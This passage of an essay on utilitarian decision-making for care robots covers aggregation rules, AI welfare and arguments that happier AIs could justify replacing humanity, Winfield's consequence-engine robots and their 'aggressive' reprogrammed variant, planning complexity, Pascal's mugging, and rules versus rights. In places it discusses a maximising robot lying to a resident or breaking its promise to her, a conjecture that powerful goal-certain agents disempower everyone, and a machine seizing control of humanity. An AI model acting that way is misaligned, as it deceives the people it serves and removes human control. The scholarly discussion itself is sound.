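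One solution, which Greaves attributes to Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, is to defer to people about their tastes but not about the facts. The robot would then combine the residents' utilities with its own probabilities and refuse to run the bet. This refusal is easy to accept because the bet lowers total utility under any forecast. Overruling the residents is harder to accept when they all think a walk is safe and only the robot expects a storm, since the case for doing so depends entirely on how good the robot's forecasts are.

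### Letting users set the weights

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so somebody has to choose them. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, let the robot's users choose. Each user ranks considerations, such as giving precedence to elderly people or to people with a small child, from 1 to 5. A request's score is the sum of the ranks of the considerations that apply to the person making it.

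In the paper's example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Alice has a small child and her need is urgent. She ranks small children at 4, urgency at 3 and old age at 2, so by her ranks her own request scores 7 and Bob's scores 2. Bob ranks the three at 5, 3 and 4, which gives Alice's request 8 and his own 4. The robot continues to the bathroom.

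The robot reaches a decision by negotiating with itself on behalf of both users. Each round, it makes an offer for one user, revealing one more of that user's conditions, and scores the offer by the other user's ranks. If the offer scores higher than the other user's full request, the robot accepts it. Otherwise, the users swap roles. If neither user has any conditions left to reveal, the robot falls back on a default such as first come, first served. Emergencies can override this procedure.

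Reichert and colleagues say that utilitarianism inspired their scoring, but the procedure is closer to looking for unanimity than to adding up welfare. The robot compares two requests by Alice's ranks or by Bob's, but never adds her numbers to his, so it avoids having to compare units between people. As a result, it cannot weigh a strong claim against a weak one when each user's ranks favour that user's own request. The ranks also measure how much a type of consideration matters, not how much is at stake. Alice ranks health conditions at 5, so by her ranks a man with one severe condition would score 5 and lose to a parent in a hurry, who would score 7, unless the robot treated his case as an emergency.

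The team tested the system in simulation with ten fictional users. They worked out by hand who should get precedence in each of the 45 possible pairs, once with each user interrupting the other, and the robot's decisions matched theirs in all 90 cases. Decisions took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including about a second of start-up time, even with 100 considerations per user. Because the expected answers came from the same profiles that the robot used, the test shows that the software follows its rules but doesn't show whether real people would find the results fair. In the abstract, the team also claims that the system supports negotiations among several users, but they tested only pairs and left open how to combine the results for larger groups.

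### The utility monster and the separateness of persons

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from every sacrifice people make for it than they lose, so a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

The usual first reply is that real people gain less and less welfare from each extra unit of a resource, so maximising total welfare normally means spreading resources around. Suppose h hours of the robot's time give Ann or Ben √h units of welfare and give Cara 3√h, because she enjoys company three times as much. The best way to divide 11 hours is 9 for Cara and 1 each for Ann and Ben, for a total of 11 units, against about 9.6 if they share the time equally. Everyone gets some time, though some readers will find Cara's 82% share bad enough. Nozick's monster is worse only because its gains never shrink. Utilitarians add that we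 can't really imagine such a being, and that our intuitions about it may be responses to ordinary greedy people, whose pleasure is no greater than anyone else's.

Changing the aggregation rule doesn't eliminate utility monsters. Under the square-root rule, the robot should still favor a monster that gains enough. Maximin rules out Nozick's monster, but it can turn the worst-off person into another kind of monster. If Cara is the worst off and the robot can raise her welfare only from 10 to 10.1 by spending all its time with her, maximin requires it to do so, even if Ann and Ben each fall from 90 to 11.

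Rawls argued that utilitarianism goes wrong by treating a group as if it were one person, which ignores the separateness of persons. It makes sense for Ann to suffer at the dentist today to avoid a worse toothache next month, because she is the one who benefits. But when the robot leaves Cara at 10 so that Ann and Ben can have 90, nobody compensates Cara.

But staying in has the same defect. Ann and Ben each lose 30 units so that Cara can gain 50, and nobody compensates them either. Whenever interests conflict, someone loses for someone else's benefit, so the lack of compensation can't by itself show which option is wrong. The rest of Rawls's objection is the feeling that a large loss to one person is worse than the same total loss spread over many, and a priority-weighted sum captures at least part of that. Ruling out certain trades altogether requires rights that constrain the robot's choices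 rather than another way of adding up welfare.

### Whose welfare counts

Each of these formulas applies to a list of individuals, but none determines who is on the list. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* gives "all humans in the universe" and "all sentient beings" as examples, and the theorem works equally well with either.

A commercial robot that counted only its users' welfare could block a fire exit to save its owner a minute without lowering its own score. Including bystanders is uncontroversial among utilitarians, and so is including animals, since Bentham thought that what matters is whether a being can suffer. In practice, including animals again requires deciding how much weight to give each being's welfare. If there are mice in the care home's kitchen, the choice between a poison that kills slowly and a trap that costs more depends on how a mouse's pain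 is weighed against a resident's money.

A machine that learns its goals from the people around it may leave out future people, who can't tell it what they want, even if no one decided to exclude them. Eckersley raises this concern in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, noting that pooling the preferences of existing people could amount to a dictatorship of the present.

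A designer who lets the public decide how to weigh different people's welfare still has to make ethical choices. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) discusses a proposal to infer how much to value victims' characteristics from a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare. If a culture places less value on members of a minority, a car designed to follow its answers would give them less weight too. Leaving race out of the questions avoids that result, but it is itself an ethical choice by the designers. Kim and colleagues also stress that adding up people's preferences about what happens to others is not the same as adding up everyone's welfare, because those preferences can come from prejudice.

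AI systems are the most disputed candidates for having their welfare counted. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that some future digital minds might be sentient or have other claims to moral status, although current human norms might not always suit them. A common principle is that if two beings have the same abilities and the same experiences, it doesn't matter that one is made of cells and the other of silicon. A utilitarian would find this hard to reject, because utilitarianism counts welfare wherever it occurs.

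### Happier machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this principle makes utilitarianism dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that AIs may come to get more pleasure from each watt of power than humans do. They would then be real utility monsters, and an impartial utilitarian would have to conclude that replacing humanity with them is right. Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to bring this about. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, fears a less dramatic outcome, in which these utilitarians persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing and so create a pretext for putting human needs second.

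The argument is stronger than Nozick's because it defeats the objection that each additional resource adds less welfare. Once one AI has as much as it can enjoy, the surplus resources can be used to run another copy of it.

Some replies concern the facts. Nobody knows whether AIs can have welfare, or whether theirs would be positive. An AI that escaped human control would also pursue whatever goals its training had given it, which need not include anyone's happiness. These are strong reasons for a utilitarian not to risk replacing humans with AIs now, but doubt alone isn't enough. If an AI would get 100 times as much welfare as a human from the same power, and there is a 10% chance that it can have welfare, its expected welfare is still 10 times the human's. The better argument is that extinction is irreversible, and utilitarians who expect a long future lose little by taking a century to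 find out more. But this only postpones the replacement, so it doesn't answer Hendrycks's objection, which is to the principle.

Another reply is that other theories face the same problem. Hong (2024) argues in *Group prioritarianism* that every existing theory that ranks outcomes by welfare alone would give all the resources to the happier AIs, if we also assume that we should bring about the best outcome. To avoid this, Hong proposes a new theory that extends the idea of priority to groups. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that most reasonable non-utilitarian views face the problem too, since beings with such needs could have stronger claims to state aid and scarce resources even if nobody violated anyone's rights. This weakens the case against utilitarianism in particular, but it doesn't resolve the worry about being replaced.

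Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which digital minds get nearly everything and humans are still well off. The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that this is possible because a world full of digital minds would produce vastly more. If output grew a thousandfold and humans kept 1% of it, they would have ten times as much as before. Although this deal looks good for both sides, a strict maximiser would not offer it, because the AIs would also produce more welfare with the last 1%. The compromise needs some other support, such as bargaining between the parties or doubt about whether utilitarianism is true.

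Utilitarians can also accept the conclusion and deny that it refutes their theory. Impartiality had implications that slave owners didn't want to accept, and humans may also be badly placed to judge a principle that threatens their own position. The comparison is imperfect, because slaves already existed and their owners were harming them, whereas it is far from clear that we wrong a happy AI by never creating it.

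Hendrycks's own alternative gives up impartiality. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, June 2026) proposes that an agent should add up everyone's welfare weighted by connectedness, Σ c × w, where c measures how closely a being is connected to the pattern of information that makes up the agent. This is Gips's 1991 formula with a particular choice of unequal weights. The essay *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that on this view you could matter 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. The theory also seems an odd safeguard for humans if AIs adopt it, because an AI may be most closely connected to its own copies.

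### Populations of different sizes

Replacing humans with AIs changes who exists, and so do many ordinary policies on health and housing. Choices like these are the subject of population ethics, and they are where the sum and the average part ways. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all of a short list of conditions that most people find compelling. Eckersley takes the simplest such theorem from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Leaving out some qualifications, its four conditions are:

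- Quality: some population of equally and very well-off people is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding extra people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: given a well-off group, one can add a large enough badly-off group that it would be at least as good to put everyone on the same level, even one only slightly above that of the badly off.
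- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Suppose that a population of 1,000 people at welfare level 90 satisfies the quality condition, and that lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

1. Raise the 1,000 people to 91 and add a crowd at level 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse.
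2. If the crowd is large enough, then by inequality aversion it is at least as good to have everyone at 2.
3. By egalitarian dominance, it is better still to have everyone at 3.
4. By the quality condition, the original 1,000 people at 90 are at least as good as the whole crowd at 3.

The original population would then have to be better than itself, so at least one condition must be given up. The sum violates quality. If the crowd numbers 89,000, putting everyone at level 3 gives a total of 270,000, against 90,000 for the original population. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The square-root rule also leads to it, and with a smaller crowd. About 5,500 people at level 3 are enough to outweigh the original 1,000 under that rule, compared with just over 30,000 under the sum. The average and maximin avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but violate dominance addition,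 because the extra people lower both the average and the minimum even though their lives are worth living and everyone else has gained.

Eckersley concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a single, certain utility function, because any such function ranks all outcomes and so must violate one of the conditions. Learning the function from people doesn't avoid the problem, because supervisors comparing options two at a time may well endorse each of the four steps. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a machine that rejects a particular condition while people disagree so much about which to reject, though some philosophers do defend the Repugnant Conclusion. He also thinks the problem matters now, because a system that allocates doctors' time already trades off length of life, quality of life and fertility.

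His alternative is to make the machine uncertain, in one of two ways. It could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but these must include at least two of the four steps in the cycle, because any three steps settle the fourth. Or it could assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every possible ranking breaks at least one of the four steps, so the probabilities that each step is broken add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of k steps, this minimum is 1/k.

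This approach keeps the machine from sacrificing the same principle every time. It can act when one option is clearly better and ask a human when the margin is small, but it often won't know what to do. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking for help, choosing at random and looking for a better option as possible responses, and admits that none of them is ideal. Doing nothing can violate a condition just as acting can, and the human it asks faces the same theorem. A machine with unranked outcomes can also end up with a worse outcome than it started with. If it can't rank A against B, or B against a slightly worse version of A, it may swap A for B and then B for the worse version. And if it uses its probabilities to calculate an average score for each outcome and maximises that, it has a single utility function again.

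Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower everyone else, and that agents uncertain of their goals will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of goals. He proves neither conjecture. The second looks doubtful, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that can't decide between a hundred goals may still have reason to seize these things.

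## Predicting consequences in limited time

The fall alarm example gave the robot two actions, two outcomes and a probability for each. A working robot has to come up with these itself, and quickly, because Ben may be lying on the floor while it calculates.

### A robot with a simulator inside

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a consequence engine, the kind of internal simulation mentioned earlier. The engine simulates each possible action, predicts where everyone will end up, and passes the results on for scoring. In their illustration, a robot and a human are heading for a hole. They rate danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a slow collision at 4.

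| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot looks after itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, so here it bumps into her.

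Adding the two danger columns would give the same answer, since the collision scores 8 in total and the next best actions score 10. But if a collision scored 6 for both the human and the robot, a robot that added the scores would let her fall, while Winfield's rule would still save her. The rule is closer to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Winfield's rule agrees with utilitarianism only if the robot has no welfare of its own and repairs cost nobody anything.

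The experiments used an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, standing in for the human, couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulator at about 600 times real speed. The robot made a new decision every half second, which left time for about 300 seconds of simulation. That was enough to simulate moving to each of 30 points on a grid and follow each move for 10 seconds. The scoring was more complicated than the table, because it combined a pull towards the robot's own goal with a stronger pull towards anyone in danger.

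On its own, the robot avoided the hole. When one other robot stood in for a human, the first robot drove across its path and made it swerve away. The team reports a 100% success rate in these two trials but doesn't give the number of runs.

They then added a second stand-in, so that two robots headed for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) reports in the blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* that, in 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3, and neither in 14, although it had time to save one. In those 14 runs, it started towards one robot, turned towards the other, and lost too much time to save either.

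This hesitation is a fault in the prediction as much as in the ethics. The simulator assumed that the robot would continue its chosen action for 10 seconds, but the robot chose again half a second later, with no memory of its last decision. When two rescues score almost the same, a tiny change in anyone's position is enough to reverse the choice. The team did not program a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists should choose it. That seems too modest, because although ethicists may disagree about whom to save, hardly any would object to picking one person at random and sticking with that choice, as robots do in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*.

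### One line of code

In a later version, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), humanoid robots have an "ethical layer" that simulates a few possible actions about once a second and can override the robot's current goal. It switches to a new action only if that action scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. This margin prevents needless switching, but by itself it doesn't determine which of two equally good rescues a robot should begin.

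They tested the layer in four situations, again with a second robot playing the human. The robot kept away from a dangerous spot when nothing else was at stake, and went there when the human ordered it to. It blocked the human's path to the spot at some risk to itself, even when it had orders to go elsewhere, which it carried out afterwards. These were demonstrations in a nearly empty room with only two places to go, and the robot's model of a human assumed that people walk in straight lines.

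The same design can do harm just as easily. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had the two humanoids play a game with two buttons, one of which earned a reward and the other a penalty. Only the assistant robot knew which was which. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either one, and it assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed. It scored each predicted outcome for each player with the formula

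q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the player's final distance in metres from the wrong button. A player who ends up on that button scores about 0.08, and one who stops half a metre away scores about 0.92. A single line of code then determined which score the robot maximised.

| Version | Score maximised | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's q | Pointed to the right button if she was heading for the wrong one |
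| Competitive | its own q | Went to the right button itself, blocking her if she was heading there |
| Aggressive | minus the human's q | Pointed her to the wrong button if she was heading for the right one |

The first two versions use Gips's weighted formula, one with all the weight on the human and the other with all of it on the robot. The aggressive version gives the human a negative weight. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) says that even a typing error could reverse such a robot's priorities.

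Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, owners who change the settings, and above all hackers who might turn a fleet of driverless cars into weapons. They conclude that the risk raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. They admit that hackers can attack ordinary cars too, but argue that explicit ethics makes this easier by concentrating the car's behaviour in a few rules. This is a good reason to protect those rules carefully but a weaker reason to leave them out, because most of the danger comes from the robot's ability to predict what people will do, which any robot that helps people needs.

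### The cost of looking ahead

Winfield's first robot could keep up because it compared only 30 actions, treated each as having one outcome, and ignored any later choices. Without the last two simplifications, the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the care robot has 10 actions at each step and each action has 5 possible outcomes. One step then has 50 branches, and six steps have 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion paths. At a million paths per second, the robot would need over four hours to check them all, and looking one step further would take about nine days. A computer a thousand times faster could look only one step further in the same four hours.

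If many paths lead to the same situation, a planner can save work by calculating that situation's value once and reusing it. Engineers solve small Markov decision processes this way. But the number of situations grows quickly too. If each of 20 residents can be in any of 5 conditions, there are about 95 trillion combinations.

Planning several chores is also difficult because the value of one can depend on the others. Mopping the hall and walking Ben to the garden are both useful, but the walk should come first. With 10 chores, there are 1,023 possible sets, or about 9.9 million possible plans if the order matters.

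### What complexity theory adds

A cleverer method might avoid checking every path. Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, regardless of the computer. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. A problem is NP-hard if its being tractable would make every problem whose solutions are easy to check tractable too. Most theorists believe no NP-hard problem is tractable, but nobody has proved it.

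Many of a utilitarian robot's tasks are at least this hard. Choosing the most valuable set of chores that fits into a shift is NP-hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary Bayesian network, the kind of model planned for Utilibot, is also NP-hard. If the robot can observe only part of its surroundings, finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

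Two analyses differ on whether deontology takes less computation than consequentialism. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined the condition an action must satisfy under each of several theories and analysed how long it would take to check. Hedonism's condition was the quickest to check, while consequentialism and deontology were equally complex, both taking exponential time in the worst case. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) studied plans and found that judging a plan by whether its acts are permissible in themselves takes time proportional to its length, but judging it by utilitarian standards is PSPACE-complete.

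The two results differ because they rest on different models of a duty. A robot can check a plan for lies by reading through it once, but to tell whether the plan is the best available, it has to know what the alternatives would lead to. A duty to prevent harm also requires prediction, so duties are easy to check only if they concern the acts themselves. Estimating a few consequences is practical for a robot, but finding the best action usually isn't. This complicates Winfield's claim on Robohub that consequentialist ethics is the practical kind to build because a robot can estimate consequences.

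In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. It held that every method needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives one of the faster algorithms, which also counts the solutions. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow lists results that had relied on the hypothesis. One of them concerns finding the largest group in which everyone is connected to everyone else. The care robot faces this problem when choosing the largest group of residents who all get on with each other for an outing. The result that this takes exponential time assumed the hypothesis, so that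 bound is no longer supported. The problem is still NP-hard, because NP-hardness never depended on the hypothesis.

The discovery won't make robots any faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method practical solvers already use.

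### Good enough answers

One reply is that a robot needs only a good action, not the best one. Hardness results describe the worst case, and the cases a robot encounters may be much easier. Simple methods can find a set of chores within 1% of the best in reasonable time, but even approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general.

The robot can use sampling instead of following all 15.6 billion paths. It simulates a thousand random futures for each action and averages the scores. Accuracy depends on the number of samples and how much the scores vary, not on the number of paths. Suppose a detailed simulation of Ben's room ends in a real fall one time in ten. The robot should then go to him, since 0.1 is above the threshold of 0.08. A thousand simulations would lead it to the wrong choice only about 2% of the time.

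Sampling tends to miss rare disasters. Suppose Ann's soup is on the hob, and leaving it there carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire that would do a million units of harm. The expected loss is 10 units, more than the expected gain of 6 units from answering an alarm when one in five alarms is real. The robot should therefore turn off the hob first, but a thousand simulations have a 99% chance of including no fires. Engineers can make the simulator produce more fires and then reduce their weight in the average, though this works well only for disasters that someone has thought of.

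Similarly, a robot that looks only 10 seconds ahead can stop Ben from falling into a hole, but it can't predict that fetching everything for him will make him lose the strength to walk. Designers can attach a value to the situation at the end of the horizon, so that "Ben has walked today" scores higher than "Ben has sat all day". But someone has to supply that value, which is itself a prediction about the following months.

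Things also get worse while a robot deliberates, so a utilitarian robot should stop once the expected improvement in its choice is smaller than the harm of the delay. Finding that point is another prediction problem, so in practice the designer sets a time limit, such as the half second Winfield's team used.

Because of these shortcuts, the robot's builders can no longer defend its choice as the best in expectation. They can say only that it chose the best of the options it tried, according to a rough estimate. In *Everybody wants to rule the future*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer raises this problem for longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. The writer argues that longtermists must either show that their planning problems belong to a decidable class or concede that they rely on heuristics, which carry no special moral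 authority. This demand is too strict for the care home, where a rough estimate that Ben needs help is reason enough for the robot to go to him. The objection is stronger when someone uses an estimate of the next million years to justify a sacrifice now.

### Effects nobody can foresee

More computing power would not help with facts that nobody can discover in advance. In an article published in 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that our ignorance of such facts makes utilitarianism useless as a guide. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Ordinary acts can have effects like this because they change who is born. If the care robot keeps a nurse talking for five minutes, she gets home later and may conceive a different child, whose descendants will affect the world for as long as there are people. The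 robot can foresee only a tiny part of the total consequences, so it has almost no idea which act is best.

One reply is that effects fade, like ripples on a pond. Some do, but a change in who exists can grow with every generation.

A better reply uses expected utility. The robot has no reason to think the delay is more likely to lead to a tyrant than to prevent one. The unknown effects therefore have the same expected value for both actions and cancel out, however large they are. If checking on Ben is worth 6 units in the foreseeable future, it is worth 6 units overall. Lenman doubted that we can treat possibilities as equally likely just because we don't know which is more likely. But if we can't, the robot has no reason to help Ben rather than ignore him, and accepting that seems a worse mistake.

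The reply fails when there are reasons on both sides that don't cancel, which Greaves calls "complex" cluelessness. Suppose a company is deciding whether to put robots in every care home in a country. The robots might free staff to spend more time with residents, or give families an excuse to stop visiting, and either habit could last for generations. If the long-run effect could plausibly be anywhere from −100 to +100 units per resident, a foreseeable gain of 6 isn't enough to decide the question. The company can run trials and choose options that are easy to reverse, but these only reduce its ignorance about the next few years. So cluelessness is a much bigger problem for large policies than for a single robot answering an alarm, though a machine that makes the same choice in thousands of homes is in effect setting a policy.

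Other moral theories don't avoid this problem entirely. Anyone who thinks we have some reason to do good has to ask which acts do good in the long run. Deontologists can at least say that the robot should keep its promise to Ann, whatever effects that has in a thousand years.

### Tiny chances of huge stakes

Maximizing expected utility also leads to strange choices when probabilities are extremely small. Suppose the robot can either give Ann her painkillers, which is certain to produce 10 units of welfare, or do something with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 10¹² units. The second option has an expected value of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 units, so the robot chooses it and Ann gets no painkillers, even though the choice will almost certainly benefit nobody.

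This makes the robot easy to exploit. A visitor could ask for the medicine and promise to create 10¹² units of welfare in return, by means he won't explain. If the robot decides that a one-in-a-billion chance of his delivering is too high and lowers it to one in a trillion, he can promise a million times more. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. The robot should probably treat bigger promises as proportionally less believable. That would deal with the visitor, but it doesn't help when the long shot comes from physics or medicine and the small probability is well founded.

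One remedy is to cap utility. If W is the welfare an action produces, the robot could maximise the expected value of 1,000 × (1 − e^(−W/1,000)), which never exceeds 1,000. Ann's painkillers then score 9.95 and the long shot scores about a millionth, so the robot gives Ann the painkillers.

This scoring rule makes the robot extremely cautious about large benefits. Suppose it can either give each of 1,000 people 5 units for certain, or take a gamble with a 99% chance of giving each of them 1,000 units and a 1% chance of giving them nothing. The certain option produces 5,000 units and scores 993. The gamble produces a million units if it succeeds, but scores only 990. The robot therefore picks the certain option, although each person's expected gain from the gamble is 990 units. This violates the Pareto principle behind Harsanyi's theorem, as the square-root rule does. Capping each person's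 utility before adding would respect the principle, but the visitor could get around that cap by promising to help more people.

Discounting the future instead reduces the value of distant outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, 10¹² units that arrive in 500 years count as about 240,000, and a one-in-a-billion chance of them is worth almost nothing. Discounting also makes cluelessness less troubling, because distant effects hardly count. But it does nothing about a tiny chance of a huge benefit tomorrow, and it implies that one death today is worse than four million deaths in 500 years. Discounting only for the chance that humanity won't survive that long is easier to defend. If that chance is 0.1% a year, however, the one-in-a-billion chance would still be worth about 600 units, and Ann would still go without.

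A designer could instead tell the robot to ignore any chance below, say, 1 in 100,000. Sensible people do something similar, and it stops the visitor. But if ten million robots each ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance of starting a fire, they will start about ten fires a day. To avoid this, the designer would have to apply the cutoff to the policy that all the robots share, not to each robot's separate choices.

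## Rules, rights and the limits of maximising

Suppose the care robot is halfway down the stairs with Ann, who can't manage them alone, when Ben's alarm goes off. Ben felt dizzy this morning, so the chance of a real fall is one half. Help is worth 50 units to him if it comes at once, but only 30 if the robot takes Ann to the bottom first. Ann loses 4 units by waiting, wherever she waits. On the stairs she also has a 10% chance of falling and losing another 50.

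| Action | Ben's expected gain | Ann's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ann on the stairs and go to Ben | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Take Ann down first, then go to Ben | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Ignore the alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The home has a rule, "never leave Ann on the stairs", and the robot has promised Ann to keep it. An act-utilitarian robot breaks both to gain 5 units. It also lies to her about how long it will be gone if the lie keeps her calm. The main moral objection to utilitarian machines is that a maximiser will lie, break its word or harm one person whenever doing so produces a higher total.

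Utilitarians usually reply that the table leaves out some harms. Ann may be terrified, and the other residents may stop trusting the robot. If those harms add up to more than 5 units, the robot should keep its promise. They probably do in most real cases, but this reasoning makes Ann's protection depend on how upset she gets. If she has dementia and will soon forget being left, and nobody else is watching, the robot will still break its promise and leave her.

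### Integrity and rights

*There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2009) separates two complaints against utilitarianism that have different force for machines. One concerns the agent's integrity. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and argued that if the man needs an impartial justification for choosing his wife, he has "one thought too many". A consistent utilitarian must be ready to give up a marriage, a friendship or a life's work whenever maximising total utility requires it, which Williams saw as an attack on a person's integrity.

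Grau thinks this objection is strong against human utilitarians but weak against robots. A robot has no marriage, and its designers largely decide whether it has any projects of its own. He adds that it may be wrong to build a robot with a life that matters to it and then make it put a utilitarian calculation ahead of that life, which gives designers a reason not to give robots such a life.

The other complaint is that utilitarianism can justify violating a person's rights. A doctor could kill one lonely, unhappy patient and use the organs to save five others who would enjoy their lives more. If that maximises welfare, a utilitarian has to approve. This complaint applies equally if the doctor is a robot, because the patient's right not to be killed doesn't depend on the killer's inner life. Grau's main example is the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer takes control of humanity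 to save it from itself. Viewers get no reason to doubt the computer's forecasts, yet they are meant to want the machines to lose.

The film's hero has a grudge against robots because one once saved him from drowning instead of saving a young girl. His chance of survival was 45% and hers was 11%. To maximise expected welfare, the robot should have tried to save her only if her survival was worth more than about four times his. Grau allows that it might have been, given her age, but thinks the hero objects to the robot calculating at all. That objection is harder to accept, since a rescuer who refuses to consider the odds will save fewer people.

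A better utilitarian reply to the organ case is that nobody would go to a hospital known to kill patients for their organs, so a policy of killing them would lower total welfare. This reply is more convincing for robots than for doctors, because thousands of robots may run the same code and somebody is likely to find out what it does. It gives a utilitarian designer a reason to build a robot that doesn't maximise welfare case by case. The designer then has to decide how to build rules into the robot.

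### Writing the rules into the utility function

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a machine can follow rules and still be a maximiser. His agent has a utility function u that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history, the sequence of everything the agent has done and observed, (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). Because a history includes actions, such as lying, as well as their results, u can assign lower utility when the agent has broken more rules or more serious ones. It can also settle cases in which every available action breaks some rule, which a plain list of rules leaves open.

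He claims that a utility function can express any ethics that ranks histories completely and transitively. This holds if the histories can be put in a list, even an infinite one. Each history in turn can then be given a number between those of its nearest neighbours among those already numbered, because there is always another number between any two.

Difficulties arise when outcomes are uncertain. In Hibbard's example, an armed police robot sees a hitman aiming at a victim. Outcomes score at least 0.4 if the victim is only wounded and at most 0.2 if the victim dies, whatever happens to the hitman. With Hibbard's probabilities, shooting has an expected score of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots.

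With these numbers, the robot always puts the victim first when outcomes are certain, but not always when they involve risk. Killing the hitman and saving the victim scores 0.8, while both escaping unhurt scores 1. Suppose a shot would certainly achieve the first result, and holding fire would leave the hitman unhurt and the victim with a chance q of dying. Holding fire then scores 1 − 0.8q, so the robot would hold fire for any q below 25%. That choice may be reasonable, but, as with the umbrella, it depends on the gaps between the numbers and not just on their order.

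The same thing happens on the stairs. If leaving Ann carries a penalty of 10, that option drops from 16 units to 6 and the robot takes her down first. If a camera then shows that Ben really has fallen, leaving Ann is worth 41 units before the penalty and 31 after it, while taking her down is worth 26, so the robot leaves her. A penalty of 20 would prevent that. But if Ben's heart has stopped, and help is worth 400 units now or 100 after the delay, leaving Ann is worth 295 units more than taking her down before any penalty, and even a penalty of 200 isn't enough.

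Many people would want the robot to go to Ben in that case. But if a stopped heart can outweigh the penalty, enough trivial benefits can too. If 250 people would each lose one unit because the robot started their film late, the robot would accept the penalty of 200 and leave Ann on the stairs.

An infinite penalty prevents this but causes worse problems. The robot's battery always has some chance, say one in a million, of failing and stranding Ann halfway down. One millionth of an infinite penalty is still infinite, so the robot would never take her on the stairs. If she were already there, every action would score minus infinity and the robot would have no basis for choosing. The designer could instead tell it to minimise the chance of stranding Ann and consider welfare only to break ties. It would then let Ben die to reduce her risk from one in a million to one in two million. This rule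 also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, so no ordinary utility function can represent it. Hibbard's limits of 0 and 1 also exclude infinite penalties.

Even a well-chosen penalty can misrepresent a right. If the score depends on how many times the robot breaks the rule, the robot should leave Ann on the stairs today to avoid having to leave her there twice tomorrow. Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights" and instead thought of rights as limits on what one may do. A more elaborate function could avoid this trade-off by giving special weight to what the robot does now.

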